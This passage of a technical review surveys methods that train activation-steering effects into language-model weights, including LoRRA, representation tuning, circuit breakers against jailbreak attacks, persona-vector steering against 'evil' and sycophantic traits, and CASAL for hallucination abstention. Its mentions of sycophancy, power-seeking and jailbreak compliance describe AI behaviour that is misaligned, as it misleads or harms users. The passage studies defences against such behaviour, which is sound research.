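Their alternative, low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA), trains a LoRA to produce shifted activations without the extra runs. Let h(x) be the original model's activations at some layer, and let x⁺ and x⁻ be the input with the truthful and untruthful instructions. The target for that layer is

h(x) + α[h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)]

and the loss is the distance between this target and the adapted model's activations on x alone, over the tokens of the response, added up over the chosen layers. The full formula can also include a fixed steering vector, which the honesty experiment left out. The training text came from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses, so the model saw no questions from the test.

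That test was TruthfulQA, in which the model has to choose a true answer over common misconceptions. Accuracy in per cent for two sizes of Llama 2 was:

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| One fixed vector for all inputs | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| Contrast vectors for each input | 47.9 | 54.0 |

LoRRA kept about two thirds of the gain from contrast vectors and clearly outperformed the fixed vector. The trained LoRA can be merged into the weights, so a query takes no more compute than it did before training.

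LoRRA's training took only 40 to 80 steps, with 16 examples per step. Each example needs three passes through the original model and one training pass through the adapted one, which together take about as much compute as six ordinary passes. Contrast vectors add at least two passes to each query, so LoRRA would save more compute than its training used within roughly 4,000 queries of similar length. Amortisation is much more worthwhile here than for a fixed vector.

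The missing third does not cleanly measure the amortisation gap. Zou and colleagues used α = 5 for the training targets but a coefficient of 0.25 for steering at run time, and they chose when to stop training by accuracy on a separate set of science questions. LoRRA's target shift was therefore twenty times as large as the steering shift, and training presumably stopped well short of it. Contrast vectors are also not the solution of any optimisation problem, so a student could in principle outperform them.

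LoRRA's loss has no separate term to protect other behaviour, although the target does include the original activations. In one check on side effects, Zou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model away from immoral and power-seeking behaviour and had it play 30 text-based games. Its immorality score fell from 100.2 to 93.5 and its power score from 106.2 to 100.0, while its average reward barely changed (19.5 to 19.4). Training towards such behaviour raised both scores and lowered the reward to 16.8.

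### A per-input search compressed into a prefix

Contrast vectors take extra computation for each input, but they involve no search. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Control of LLM Behaviors by Compressing Suffix Gradient into Prefix Controller*, came closer to amortised optimisation in the strict sense. Their procedure, SelfControl, has the model write a response and then asks it a question such as whether the response was happy. The objective is

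S = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

For example, if the model gives "Yes" a probability of 30% and "No" 10%, S is 0.75. The program computes the gradient of S with respect to the model's internal representation of the prompt, moves the representation a step in that direction and generates new responses. It repeats this several times, each time continuing from the highest-scoring response.

Cai and colleagues ran the search on a set of prompts, kept the high-scoring results and trained a prefix to reproduce them, so that new prompts would not need a search. The prefix is a short sequence of learned vectors placed before the prompt at every layer. Its training loss is the mean squared error between the model's representations with the prefix and those found by the search, so this is ordinary regression on solved examples. The prefix adds almost no time to a query, but it leaves the model's weights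 unchanged, so the software that runs the model still has to support it. The search also relies on the model's own assessment of its response, and any errors in that assessment would carry over to a prefix trained on the results.

### Representation tuning

Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, trained a fixed honesty vector v into Llama-2-13b-chat. The main part of the loss is

½ · (1 − cos(h, v)) / 2

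where h is the activation vector of the model in training. The cosine is 1 when h and v point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the loss runs from 0 to ½. An ordinary token loss with a lower weight rewards the correct answer and keeps the output from degenerating.

Unlike LoRRA's target, this one removes the parts of the activation that don't lie along v. Suppose v = (1, 0) and the original activation is (1, 2). Steering with strength 2 gives (3, 2), which leaves the second coordinate unchanged. The cosine loss reaches zero only at positive multiples of v, such as (3, 0), which set the second coordinate to zero. If training continued to the minimum, every prompt would produce an activation in the same direction, and any other information about the prompt encoded in that direction would be lost. Ackerman found that it was easy to go too far and get gibberish, and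 that careful tuning of the settings was crucial.

Ackerman computed the vector from true and false statements, paired with instructions to pretend to be honest or dishonest, and then trained on the same statements without the instructions. The cosine loss applied to layers 11 to 17 at one position, just before the answer. A comparison model learned only to give the correct letter, A or B. Ackerman then gave the models 41 open-ended prompts, some posing moral dilemmas and others giving the model a reason to lie, such as a commission for selling holidays at a dirty resort. Two other language models judged whether each response was more or less honest than the original model's. The counts, with ties left out, were:

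| Model | More / less honest, judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | More / less honest, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Steered at run time | 25 / 12 | 21 / 12 |
| Trained on correct letters | 13 / 11 | 14 / 10 |
| Representation tuning | 28 / 7 | 28 / 5 |

Representation tuning did significantly better than training on the letters. It also did better than run-time steering on these prompts, but the difference was not statistically significant. On multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, it improved accuracy, while steering had little effect. The tuned models predicted ordinary text about as well as the original, although Ackerman had the impression that small changes to a prompt affected them more.

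The comparison with letter training is not fully direct, partly because the two methods changed different weights. Representation tuning adjusted only parts of the attention blocks, while letter training adjusted all the weights in the same layers. Learning to output one correct letter is also a weak way to teach honesty in conversation, so training on honest open-ended answers would have been a stronger baseline.

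### Representation rerouting

In June 2024, three months before Ackerman's paper, LoRRA's training set-up had already served a different purpose. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, wanted to stop a model from completing harmful responses, however an attacker had phrased the request. Their method, representation rerouting, has no steering vector to reproduce. For harmful text, the loss is

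max(0, cos(h, h′))

where h is the original model's activation and h′ the new model's. The two are identical at the start, so the cosine is 1, and training pushes it down until the new activation is perpendicular to the old. The loss does not specify where the activation should go instead. For harmless text, a second term, ‖h − h′‖, penalises any change at all. Training begins with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

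On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rerouting reduced the average success rate across nine kinds of attack and a no-attack condition from 38.1% to 3.8%. The score on a general test of conversation quality fell from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10. On Mistral 7B, training against specific attacks had lowered this score from 7.60 to 6.00, whereas rerouting lowered it to 7.53. The attacks date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures don't show how such a model would do against current attacks. The second term is the most explicit attempt among these early methods to limit side effects, but it can protect only behaviour that the harmless examples cover.

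### Preventative steering

In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, steering vectors for character traits such as "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. To keep a model from picking up a bad trait during fine-tuning, they added that trait's vector to the activations throughout training and removed it afterwards, a method called preventative steering.

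It may seem odd to add the trait that one wants to avoid. A one-dimensional model of the activations shows why it can work. Let b be the original model's activation along the trait vector, a the level that fits the training data best, ε the amount that steering supplies and w the change that comes from the weights. If the loss is

½(b + w + ε − a)²

then training ends at w = a − b − ε. Take b = 0 and a = 1. Without steering, the weights learn the whole trait and w = 1. With ε = 1 the vector already supplies what the data call for, and w = 0. With ε = 2 it supplies too much, so the weights learn to counteract it and w = −1. Once the vector is gone, the activation is −1, further from the trait than before training.

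Distillation has the opposite effect. An unsteered student trained to match a model steered by ε ends at w = +ε. Preventative steering uses the same vector but is not amortised steering, because it trains the weights to offset the vector, whereas LoRRA trains them to replace it.

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious advice. The gradient pushed activations towards the "evil" vector without steering, and away from it with steering at ε = 2. After training, the activations of the model trained without steering had moved 5.7 units along the vector, while those of the model trained with it had moved 7.0 units in the opposite direction. As the one-dimensional model predicts, the training loss was lowest at about ε = 0.75, and larger values supplied more of the trait than was needed to fit the data.

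The reversed gradient is only a partial explanation. When Grant and colleagues removed the component of the gradient along the vector during preventative steering, the trait score rose from 23.6 to 43.2 out of 100, still far below the 90.0 of an undefended model trained for the same length of time.

In their main experiment, the undefended model scored 91.7 for "evil". Preventative steering reduced this to 63.3 at ε = 1, 33.3 at ε = 2 and 2.8 at ε = 9. A random vector of the same length as the "evil" one hardly helped. Stronger settings also blocked harmless learning. When all the malicious responses were in capital letters, the undefended model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, while the model trained with ε = 2 wrote only 50.8% that way.

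The defence does not work for every trait. On Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, it reduced the score for a learned habit of talking like a pirate from 95.2 to 2.5, but the score for hallucination only from 99.2 to 98.5. For hallucination, the gradient already pointed away from the vector before steering, so there was no push towards the trait for steering to reverse.

Chen and Arditi got better results for hallucination in their experiment with new facts. Preventative steering returned the model's hallucination rate to its original level with 79% accuracy on the facts, compared with 37% for run-time steering, and MMLU accuracy did not fall. They steered all layers, whereas Grant and colleagues steered one. Chen and Arditi's training data was also true, so the model could learn all of it without becoming more likely to hallucinate.

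MMLU accuracy says little about safety, however. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, trained three models on data that display sycophancy or hallucination and measured how often each then complied with harmful requests. Without steering, the trait scores were between 89% and 100%. The table compares no steering with the strongest setting they tried, ε = 3:

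| Model | Trait | Trait score with steering | Harmful requests that succeeded, without → with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

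MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the steering strength changed. The hallucination vector affected the models' refusals much more than their hallucination. This mostly made the models safer, perhaps because training on the hallucination data had damaged their refusals and steering prevented some of the damage. With the sycophancy vector, results improved on some safety tests and worsened on others. On Qwen2.5-14B, for instance, compliance with a second set of unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be noise.

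### The case for training the behaviour directly

Nina Panickssery, who worked on early steering experiments with Llama 2, questioned the whole approach in an online comment. Panickssery asked why developers who are willing to change a model's behaviour don't train for the behaviour they want, with better data or a better reward. Steering relies on a hand-designed method for choosing and applying a vector, and in machine learning more training has often worked better than such methods.

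The same comment replies that a model develops its own concepts during training, and that some changes may be easiest to express in terms of those concepts. A developer may be able to find the activation direction for such a change without knowing how to describe it in a prompt or which training examples would produce it.

One response was that this applies better to features from a sparse autoencoder than to vectors from contrasting prompts, because the prompts' author has already put the target into words. Panickssery thought that a contrast vector might still come closer to the model's natural concept than fine-tuning on the same prompts would, because a single direction leaves less room to fit accidental details. Another commenter argued that training a model for a behaviour does not guarantee that it acquires the intended goal. That is a reason to steer at run time, but a weaker reason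 to train steering into the weights, because the result also depends on how training generalises.

An experiment could settle much of this by giving both approaches the same examples and the same number of trainable parameters, adjusting them until the target behaviour is equally strong, and then comparing side effects and performance on unfamiliar inputs. Repeating it with more data would show whether the vector's advantage, if any, is only that it needs fewer examples. Some targets should be features that nobody can describe well, because the reply's prediction is clearest for those.

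The evidence so far is partial. In a toy setting without language models, *Steering Clear* (Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2024) found that steering vectors usually did better than more flexible methods when data were scarce, but got worse as the task became more complex. The flexible methods lost accuracy on complex tasks only when they had too little data. Ackerman's honesty results fit the idea that a vector generalises better from narrow data, though the alternative in that comparison was weak. The CASAL paper later compared a trained-in steering effect with several standard kinds of fine-tuning.

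In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on two sizes of Gemma 2, with 72 pairs of examples for each of up to 500 concepts. No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects. This favours Panickssery's objection, since the effect of a prompt can be distilled into the weights without any steering vector. But every concept in the test had a description in words, and according to the reply, steering should help least with such concepts.

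Inoculation prompting is a text-based alternative to preventative steering. It adds an instruction to show the bad trait to the prompts during training and removes it afterwards. In experiments by Grant and colleagues, it prevented "evil" about as well as the vector did on Qwen2.5-7B, and much better on Llama-3.1-8B, where the trait scores were 0.9 with prompts and 55.8 with the vector. The vector was better at removing a trait the model already had. Compared with further training without a defence, single prompts lowered an existing "evil" score of about 34 by 4.8 points on average, and the vector lowered it by 28.2.

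## CASAL: training one layer to reproduce steered activations

LoRRA and representation tuning push a model in the same direction on every input. This does not suit hallucination, where a model confidently makes up an answer to a question it can't answer. A developer wants the model to decline such questions and still answer the others, so the right push depends on the question. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) at Meta designed Contrastive Activation Steering for Amortized Learning (CASAL) to train this question-dependent push into the weights. Their paper, *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

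### From sampled answers to a trained layer

CASAL first sorts questions by whether the model can answer them. The model answers each question ten times, and the dataset supplies the correct answer. A question with at least seven right answers counts as known, and one with at least seven wrong answers counts as unknown. CASAL discards the rest, which made up between 5% and 8% of each dataset below. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, had about 97,000 known and 31,000 unknown questions. PopQA, a set of simple questions about people, places and works that are often obscure, had about 3,600 known and 9,900 unknown.

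The second stage works out where steering would move each question. It records the activation a at layer 16 of the model's 32, at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. The steering vector v is the mean activation for unknown questions minus the mean for known ones. Each question then gets a target:

t = a + αv if the question is unknown

t = a − αv if the question is known

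Yang and colleagues define a separate vector for known questions, which equals −v. They use α = 4, so if activations in one dimension average 0 for known questions and 1 for unknown ones, the targets average −4 and 5. To choose the layer, they steered the model at each candidate layer and looked for few hallucinations on unknown questions and high accuracy on known ones.

The third stage trains the layer to produce these targets by itself. If â is the output of the layer in training, the loss is

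E‖a + αv − â‖² + E‖a − αv − â‖²

where the first average is over unknown questions and the second over known ones. The paper's summary of the algorithm uses a for both the original activation and the trained output. Taken literally, this would make the loss a constant, because the target would move along with the output. In the fuller description in the appendix, the targets are fixed values from the original model and only â changes.

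Training uses stored inputs to the layer, so it never runs the rest of the model. It changes one or both of two large matrices in the layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. This typically takes 2 to 5 minutes on one processor, and the trained weights then replace the originals. CASAL has no token-prediction loss. Yang and colleagues present this as unusual, although LoRRA's loss also consisted only of distances between activations.

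### What the loss teaches

During training, the label decides whether a question gets +αv or −αv. The finished layer receives no labels, so it has to infer the sign from its input. Suppose a share p of the unknown questions and a share q of the known ones give the layer a particular kind of input. The contribution of these questions to the loss is

p‖a + αv − â‖² + q‖a − αv − â‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to â to zero gives

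â = a + α(p − q)/(p + q) · v = a + α(2w − 1)v

where w = p/(p + q). This is the probability that such a question is unknown, if known and unknown questions were equally common. The balancing comes from the loss, which averages over each group separately.

For example, if 18% of the unknown questions and 2% of the known ones give the layer inputs like this one, then w = 0.9 and the best output is a shift of 0.8αv. There is no shift at w = 0.5, and at w = 0.1 the shift is −0.8αv, which pushes the model towards answering. The layer therefore learns both a vector and a way to detect unknown questions.

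Even the best output has an average squared error of 4w(1 − w)α²‖v‖², which is 36% of α²‖v‖² at w = 0.9. A larger layer could not remove this error, because its input lacks the information needed to determine the label.

The detector and the vector are easy to tell apart if training changes only the last matrix of the feed-forward part. This matrix multiplies a list z of 14,336 intermediate values. The best change to it has the form αvuᵀ, where u is a list of 14,336 weights. This change adds α(u·z)v to the layer's output. The detector is u, which determines when to steer because u·z is a linear prediction of the label (+1 for unknown, −1 for known), and the vector v gives the direction.

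Using separate directions for detecting and steering is probably useful. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions in three language models, with side effects on unrelated text held equal. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for detecting the concept differed from the best one for steering it, and directions closer to the difference of means steered better. The best detecting and steering directions were less clearly distinct for "unknown", the concept relevant here.

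The derivation also shows that CASAL amortises the work of determining whether a question is unknown. Adding v takes almost no compute, but that determination requires ten answers from the model and the correct answer, which a user asking a new question does not have. Yang and colleagues describe the per-input problem as solving for a steering direction, but their method only uses v and −v, so the trained layer has to predict which of the two applies and how strongly.

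The new weights process every token of every text, but the loss covers only the last token of the question, so it doesn't limit changes at other tokens. These changes seem to do little harm. After training, MMLU accuracy was still 68.0%, GSM8K accuracy had gone from 77.5% to 77.0%, and accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 33.3% to 33.2%. A score for multi-turn conversation rose from 7.38 to 7.57.

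### Results against three kinds of fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues compared CASAL with three methods that train a LoRA. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on example responses, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, and GRPO is the reinforcement learning method described earlier. For the first two columns below, they trained on one part of a dataset and tested on another. For the third, they trained on TriviaQA and tested on EntityQA, which asks about songs, films, cities and sports players. Each cell gives, in per cent, the hallucination rate on unknown questions, then the refusal rate and accuracy on known questions.

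| Method | TriviaQA, web questions | PopQA, second group | EntityQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.7 / 7.9 / 95.8 | 74.4 / 18.2 / 91.1 | 50.7 / 12.9 / 95.8 |
| SFT | 35.4 / 15.1 / 90.3 | 24.0 / 20.9 / 85.7 | 23.1 / 29.8 / 80.8 |
| DPO | 33.8 / 16.3 / 88.1 | 24.9 / 19.2 / 84.0 | 18.3 / 22.0 / 87.4 |
| GRPO | 33.1 / 18.1 / 87.3 | 24.2 / 21.1 / 81.0 | 12.8 / 17.3 / 85.2 |
| CASAL | 32.4 / 11.7 / 90.1 | 23.4 / 19.1 / 84.3 | 11.7 / 13.8 / 95.8 |

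CASAL had the lowest hallucination rate on TriviaQA and PopQA, but by less than a point, which is within the reported margins of error. It refused fewer known TriviaQA questions than the other trained models. Its clearest advantage was on EntityQA, where it was 8 to 15 points more accurate on known questions than the others.

The original model's EntityQA results in the table are probably a copying error. Its hallucination rate and accuracy, 50.74% and 95.82%, are identical to its TriviaQA figures, and elsewhere the paper gives its accuracy on known EntityQA questions as 88.6%. It is therefore unclear how much CASAL reduced hallucination on EntityQA. The comparison with the other trained models still holds if their rows are right.

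CASAL also lowered the model's accuracy on questions it could previously answer, by 5.7 points on the TriviaQA web questions and by 6.8 on PopQA. In a separate test without a change of data source, accuracy on such questions fell from 91.1% to 85.1% on PopQA but hardly changed on TriviaQA (95.8% to 95.3%) and rose slightly on EntityQA (88.6% to 89.9%). Refusals on PopQA rose by only 1.7 points in that test, so they explain little of the six-point loss, unless the scoring missed many of them.

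Yang and colleagues tested CASAL on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. They trained layer 18 of the language part and left the vision part unchanged. On WorldCuisines, a set of questions about photographs of dishes, hallucination fell from 72.4% to 33.3%. On known questions, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 90.4%, but refusals also rose, from 13.9% to 25.4%. The other methods gave hallucination rates of 35% to 36% and refusal rates of 24% to 29%. On questions about landmarks, hallucination fell from 75.8% to 31.3% with CASAL, and refusals stayed at about 3%.

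Yang and colleagues also tried CASAL on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has 64 small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to 8 of them. Known and unknown questions mostly activated the same experts, so there was no separate group of "unknown" experts to train. They trained the experts with the same loss and kept the router fixed. They report that hallucination fell by 42.9% and that accuracy on known questions did not drop.

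As CASAL reduced hallucination, the activations for known and unknown questions moved further apart, and the two changes were closely correlated (R² = 0.945). This is weaker evidence about the mechanism than it may seem, because the loss pushes the two groups apart. In the one-dimensional example above, a perfect detector would increase the distance between the groups' averages from 1 to 9.

### How much data and computation CASAL saves

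With 640 training examples, CASAL matched or beat the hallucination rates that SFT, DPO and GRPO reached with 12,800. This data efficiency may be its most useful property. One likely reason it needs less data is that the steering vector already contains the abstaining behaviour, so the layer only has to learn when to apply it.

The second claim is that CASAL uses about 30 times fewer arithmetic operations per training token than LoRA. CASAL trains one matrix, with about 1% of the model's parameters, and uses about 1% of the computation of full fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues estimate that LoRA uses a third of the computation of full fine-tuning, which gives the factor of 30. Their estimate for LoRA is too low because it leaves out the computation for passing gradients back through the frozen weights. Including it would bring LoRA to about two thirds of full fine-tuning and the factor nearer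 to 65.

But the calculation covers only the third stage. If one token's pass through the whole model counts as one unit, then for a 20-token question with 20-token answers, sampling ten answers takes about 220 units and recording the activations takes about 11. CASAL's training then takes less than 0.1 units over three rounds, while LoRA's would take about 240. The other methods also need the sampled answers to label their data, so the total per question is about 230 units for CASAL and 460 for LoRA, a factor of two. With 20 times fewer questions, the overall factor is about 40, and most of the saving comes from needing less data.

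Better tuning might also have improved the baselines. Yang and colleagues searched over layers, learning rates and steering strengths for CASAL, but give few details of a similar search for the baselines. The recipe they print for DPO always treats an answer as preferable to a refusal, which would increase hallucination on unknown questions. DPO did reduce hallucination in their tests, so the printed recipe is presumably incomplete.

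### What the scoring counts as a hallucination

The scoring is automatic. A response to an unknown question counts as a hallucination unless it contains a phrase from a list, such as "cannot confirm" or "do not have information". A response to a known question counts as a refusal if it contains a phrase from the list, and as accurate if it contains the correct answer.

These categories can overlap. On WorldCuisines, CASAL's refusal rate of 25.4% and accuracy of 90.4% add up to 115.8%, so at least 15.8% of the responses were counted as both refusals and correct answers. The original Llama model's PopQA scores also overlap, by at least 9 points. The listed phrases include "difficult to", which could easily appear in a normal answer, so the rise in refusals on WorldCuisines may be partly a rise in cautious wording.

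The printed list of phrases cannot be the whole list that produced the results. The paper includes forty sample responses from the CASAL model to four unknown questions. Nearly all are refusals, but only ten contain a phrase from the list, which lacks wordings such as "unable to verify" and "couldn't find". The printed rule would therefore count the other 30 as hallucinations.

The rule can also miss hallucinations, because a response may contain a listed phrase and then invent something. In one sample, the model says it has no information on a Duke of Nemours but then suggests another duke, apparently invented, with dates of birth and death. One of the forty responses begins with the word "unknown" and another with the last two letters of that word, which suggests that the strong push sometimes adds stray text to the output.

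Scoring the whole response would be more reliable. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) put mixed or partial answers in a separate category when testing run-time steering with an "unknown entity" feature. Abstentions still rose from 132 to 316 out of 400 questions about unknown entities, so steering can produce real abstentions even if the CASAL scores are imprecise.

The results also omit the correct answers lost when the model declines unknown questions, because they measure accuracy only on known ones. A question that the model answers correctly in three of ten attempts counts as unknown, so always declining it loses a correct answer three times in ten. Abstention is still probably the most that this kind of steering can offer, since it rarely supplies the right answer. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tried six steering strengths on seven models and corrected none of their hallucinated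 answers.

### The comparison with steering at run time

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds a difference-of-means vector while the model is running. Yang and colleagues found that CAA and CASAL both reduced hallucination and worked best at layers 10 to 20. Applying CAA at layer 30 reduced accuracy on known questions to about 10%. They conclude that CASAL avoids side effects that make run-time steering unsuitable for real products.

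Layer 30 is a poor place for the comparison because a developer would choose a layer where CAA works well. The paper's text also conflicts with its caption for the same figure. According to the text, CASAL's accuracy at the middle layers is above 80% and CAA's refusals rise significantly in later layers. According to the caption, CASAL's accuracy is about 70% to 80% and refusals are low for both methods.

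A more basic problem is that CAA normally adds the same vector to every question, with no detector, whereas CASAL learns a detector from labelled examples. CAA would therefore do more damage on known questions even if training the effect into the weights had no advantage of its own. Before CASAL, *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) had already described how uniform steering makes models refuse instructions indiscriminately. *Dr. No* (2026) later gave the same reason for adding a detector when steering image-and-text models to abstain.

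Conditional steering would be a fairer rival. The method in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* checks the prompt once and adds the vector only if the prompt meets a condition. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, use a gradual version. They train a simple classifier on the activations and multiply the push by its probability h that the input needs steering. With a fixed vector, this gives

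a + hαv

Where the conditional method adds hαv, CASAL's best output adds (2w − 1)αv. The difference matters most when the detector is wrong. If an unknown question looks known, so that w and h are both 0.1, the conditional method adds 0.1αv, a small push towards abstaining. CASAL adds −0.8αv, which makes a confident wrong answer more likely.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested their method on toxic language, where it balanced reducing toxicity and preserving ability better than three earlier conditional methods. Their classifier takes about 8,200 operations per token at a layer the size of those in Llama-3.1-8B, while the whole model takes about 16 billion. CASAL would therefore save almost no computation compared with conditional steering. Its practical advantage would be that the finished model needs no special software.

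In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, which shares two authors with the CASAL paper, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested conditional steering on hallucination. They sampled several answers to each question and measured how much their meanings varied. When the meanings varied widely but the model's wording was confident, they steered it towards expressing doubt, in proportion to the mismatch. With Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, confident wrong answers fell from 33.7% to 21.6% of all questions, and correct answers fell from 23.5% to 21.0%. On TriviaQA, confident wrong answers fell from 23.3% to 19.0%, and correct answers fell from 71.3% to 70.6%.

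The quality of the detector mattered a great deal. On PopQA, steering with the right vector reduced confident wrong answers only to 29.7% when classifiers predicted the uncertainty from the activations, which avoids the sampling but gave a weaker detector. A random vector with the sampled uncertainty did slightly better, reducing them to 28.8%.

CASAL's results on PopQA look better than these. It cut hallucinations by about 37 percentage points and correct answers by about 2, both measured as a share of all the labelled questions. But these figures don't show which method is better, because the two experiments used different prompts and scoring, and in Ji and colleagues' experiment the model already declined 43% of PopQA questions before steering.

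Sadeghi and Becker tested a detector on PopQA by steering only the questions it flagged. Compared with steering every question, this had to keep at least 80% of the rise in abstention on wrong answers the model was unsure of, and cause at most half as many abstentions on questions the model had answered correctly. The detector protected correct answers, but only one of the three models, a Qwen model, met both criteria. A detector may therefore explain part, but not all, of CASAL's advantage over CAA, though their detector and CASAL's may differ in quality.

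A direct test would be to train a linear classifier on the same 640 questions as CASAL, add α(2w − 1)v at run time, and compare this method with CASAL at equal accuracy on known questions. If the results were the same, CASAL's advantage over CAA would come entirely from the detector. This test does not seem to have been published.

### Confident errors, reasoning and long answers

The most harmful hallucinations may be the hardest to catch this way. Sadeghi and Becker called an error confident if the model repeated the same wrong answer in at least four of five further samples, and uncertain if it did so in at most two. Steering raised abstention by 18 to 44 points on uncertain errors, but by only 2 to 5 on confident ones. CASAL's training includes consistently wrong answers, which are labelled as unknown, but Yang and colleagues do not report results for them separately. If the activations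 for confident errors resemble those for known questions, w will be low and CASAL will push the model towards repeating the error.

A model should sometimes abstain for reasons other than missing knowledge, such as a false premise or missing context in the question. CASAL's labels do not cover these cases because they come from questions with a correct answer. Yang and colleagues tested hallucination only on short factual answers, and they list long answers and reasoning models as open problems. Reasoning models may be particularly hard. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) cites a finding from Meta's AbstentionBench that reasoning ability makes models worse at abstaining. A reasoning model may also write thousands of tokens between the end of the question, where CASAL's loss applies, and the answer.

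No independent replication of CASAL seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest follow-up, *The Halt Vector* (Jayabahu and Adeleke, 2026), trains steering into a reasoning model for a different purpose, to stop it from reasoning long after it has found the answer. Jayabahu and Adeleke took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason and computed a vector from its activations before and after it settled on an answer. Steering along this vector shortened the reasoning.

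To train the effect into the weights, they found the earliest point in each chain of reasoning at which the model would answer correctly if forced to answer. They then trained the first 19 layers to produce the steered activations from that point on. As with CASAL, labelling the training data requires the correct answers, so the finished model has to recognise the right moment without them. After training on 24 problems, the model wrote about 24% less reasoning on five sets of new problems, and its accuracy stayed within about two points of the original. When they trained with a random vector instead, the reasoning on one of these sets became 3% longer.

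Jayabahu and Adeleke also compared two losses. One rewarded only movement along the vector, much as Ackerman's cosine loss did. With the strongest version of it, the model wrote 43% more and its accuracy fell to 57%. The other loss matched the whole steered activation, as CASAL does, and it worked. They think the first loss failed because it left the model free to change its activations in other directions, although their test of a version that penalised such changes was inconclusive. Their method also kept a token-prediction loss and trained only attention weights. It did worse when they added feed-forward weights, the only kind that CASAL trains.

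## Small networks that predict the steering for each input

CASAL removes the steering step from the finished model. Other methods keep that step and amortise only the search for the intervention. A trained network, or sometimes a single stored vector, replaces the slower procedure that would otherwise find the intervention for each question or new concept.

### A search for every question

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Seek in the Dark*, introduced LatentSeek, which runs a fresh search for every question. It works on the vectors z that a model computes just before it turns them into next-token probabilities. The model first writes an ordinary step-by-step answer and scores it with a reward R between −1 and 0. LatentSeek keeps the vectors for the opening of the answer, for example the first 20%, and changes each of them by a gradient step:

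zₜ ← zₜ + ηR ∇ log π(xₜ | zₜ)

Here xₜ is the token the model wrote at position t, π is the probability it gave that token, and η is the step size. The model turns the changed vectors back into tokens, writes the rest of the answer from there and scores the result. The search stops when the score passes a threshold or after about ten steps.

Because R is never positive, every step makes the current opening less likely. With one answer per step, the score affects only how long the step is and when the search stops, since any negative score gives the same direction. The search therefore keeps moving away from openings that led to poor answers until it finds a better one. This can garble the text. For example, one answer about two trains begins with broken phrases but still ends with the right distance.

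On GSM8K, LatentSeek raised average accuracy over five models from 73.4% to 83.3% with free-form answers, and from 61.6% to 77.2% when the answer had to be in JSON, a structured data format. When a constant reward of −1 replaced the model's own scores, JSON accuracy reached only 63.0%, so nearly all of that gain depends on the model identifying its bad answers. Part of the gain may also come from better formatting. Llama-3.1-8B reached 83.7% on GSM8K with LatentSeek, but a prompt with a few worked examples gave 83.4% without any search. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems, LatentSeek reached 54.6%, against 42.5% for the prompt.

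LatentSeek needed fewer than two steps per question on average across the models, but each step includes writing and scoring a new answer. Egbuna, Gaur and colleagues (2025) found in *Amortized Latent Steering* that LatentSeek took 2.3 to 10 times as long per question as ordinary step-by-step answering. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, it took 107 seconds instead of 11.

### One fixed vector in place of the search

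In Amortized Latent Steering, Egbuna and colleagues propose replacing this search with a single steering vector, v. To compute it, they had a model answer 1,500 training problems, then subtracted the average second-to-last-layer activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones. When the model answers a new question, the method compares each token's activation with v. If the cosine between them is below 0.1, which happens for about 30% of tokens, the method adds αv to the activation. Because v is computed from ordinary answers rather than LatentSeek's results, the method does not learn to predict what the search would find.

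The headline result is a speed-up of two to five times over LatentSeek, with accuracy that matches or exceeds step-by-step answering. The most striking case is Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 with free-form prompts. The fixed vector gave 91.0% accuracy at 5.2 seconds per question, compared with 75.4% at 47.0 seconds for LatentSeek and 76.0% at 9.9 seconds for the step-by-step (chain-of-thought) baseline. But Egbuna and colleagues also varied the strength α, with these results for free-form prompts:

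| Strength | MATH-500 accuracy | Seconds | GSM8K accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought baseline | 76.0% | 9.9 | 91.0% | 4.3 |
| α = 0 | 91.0% | 5.0 | 76.0% | 6.8 |
| α = 0.1 | 90.5% | 5.4 | 76.0% | 6.7 |
| α = 0.3 | 73.4% | 10.1 | 90.6% | 5.1 |
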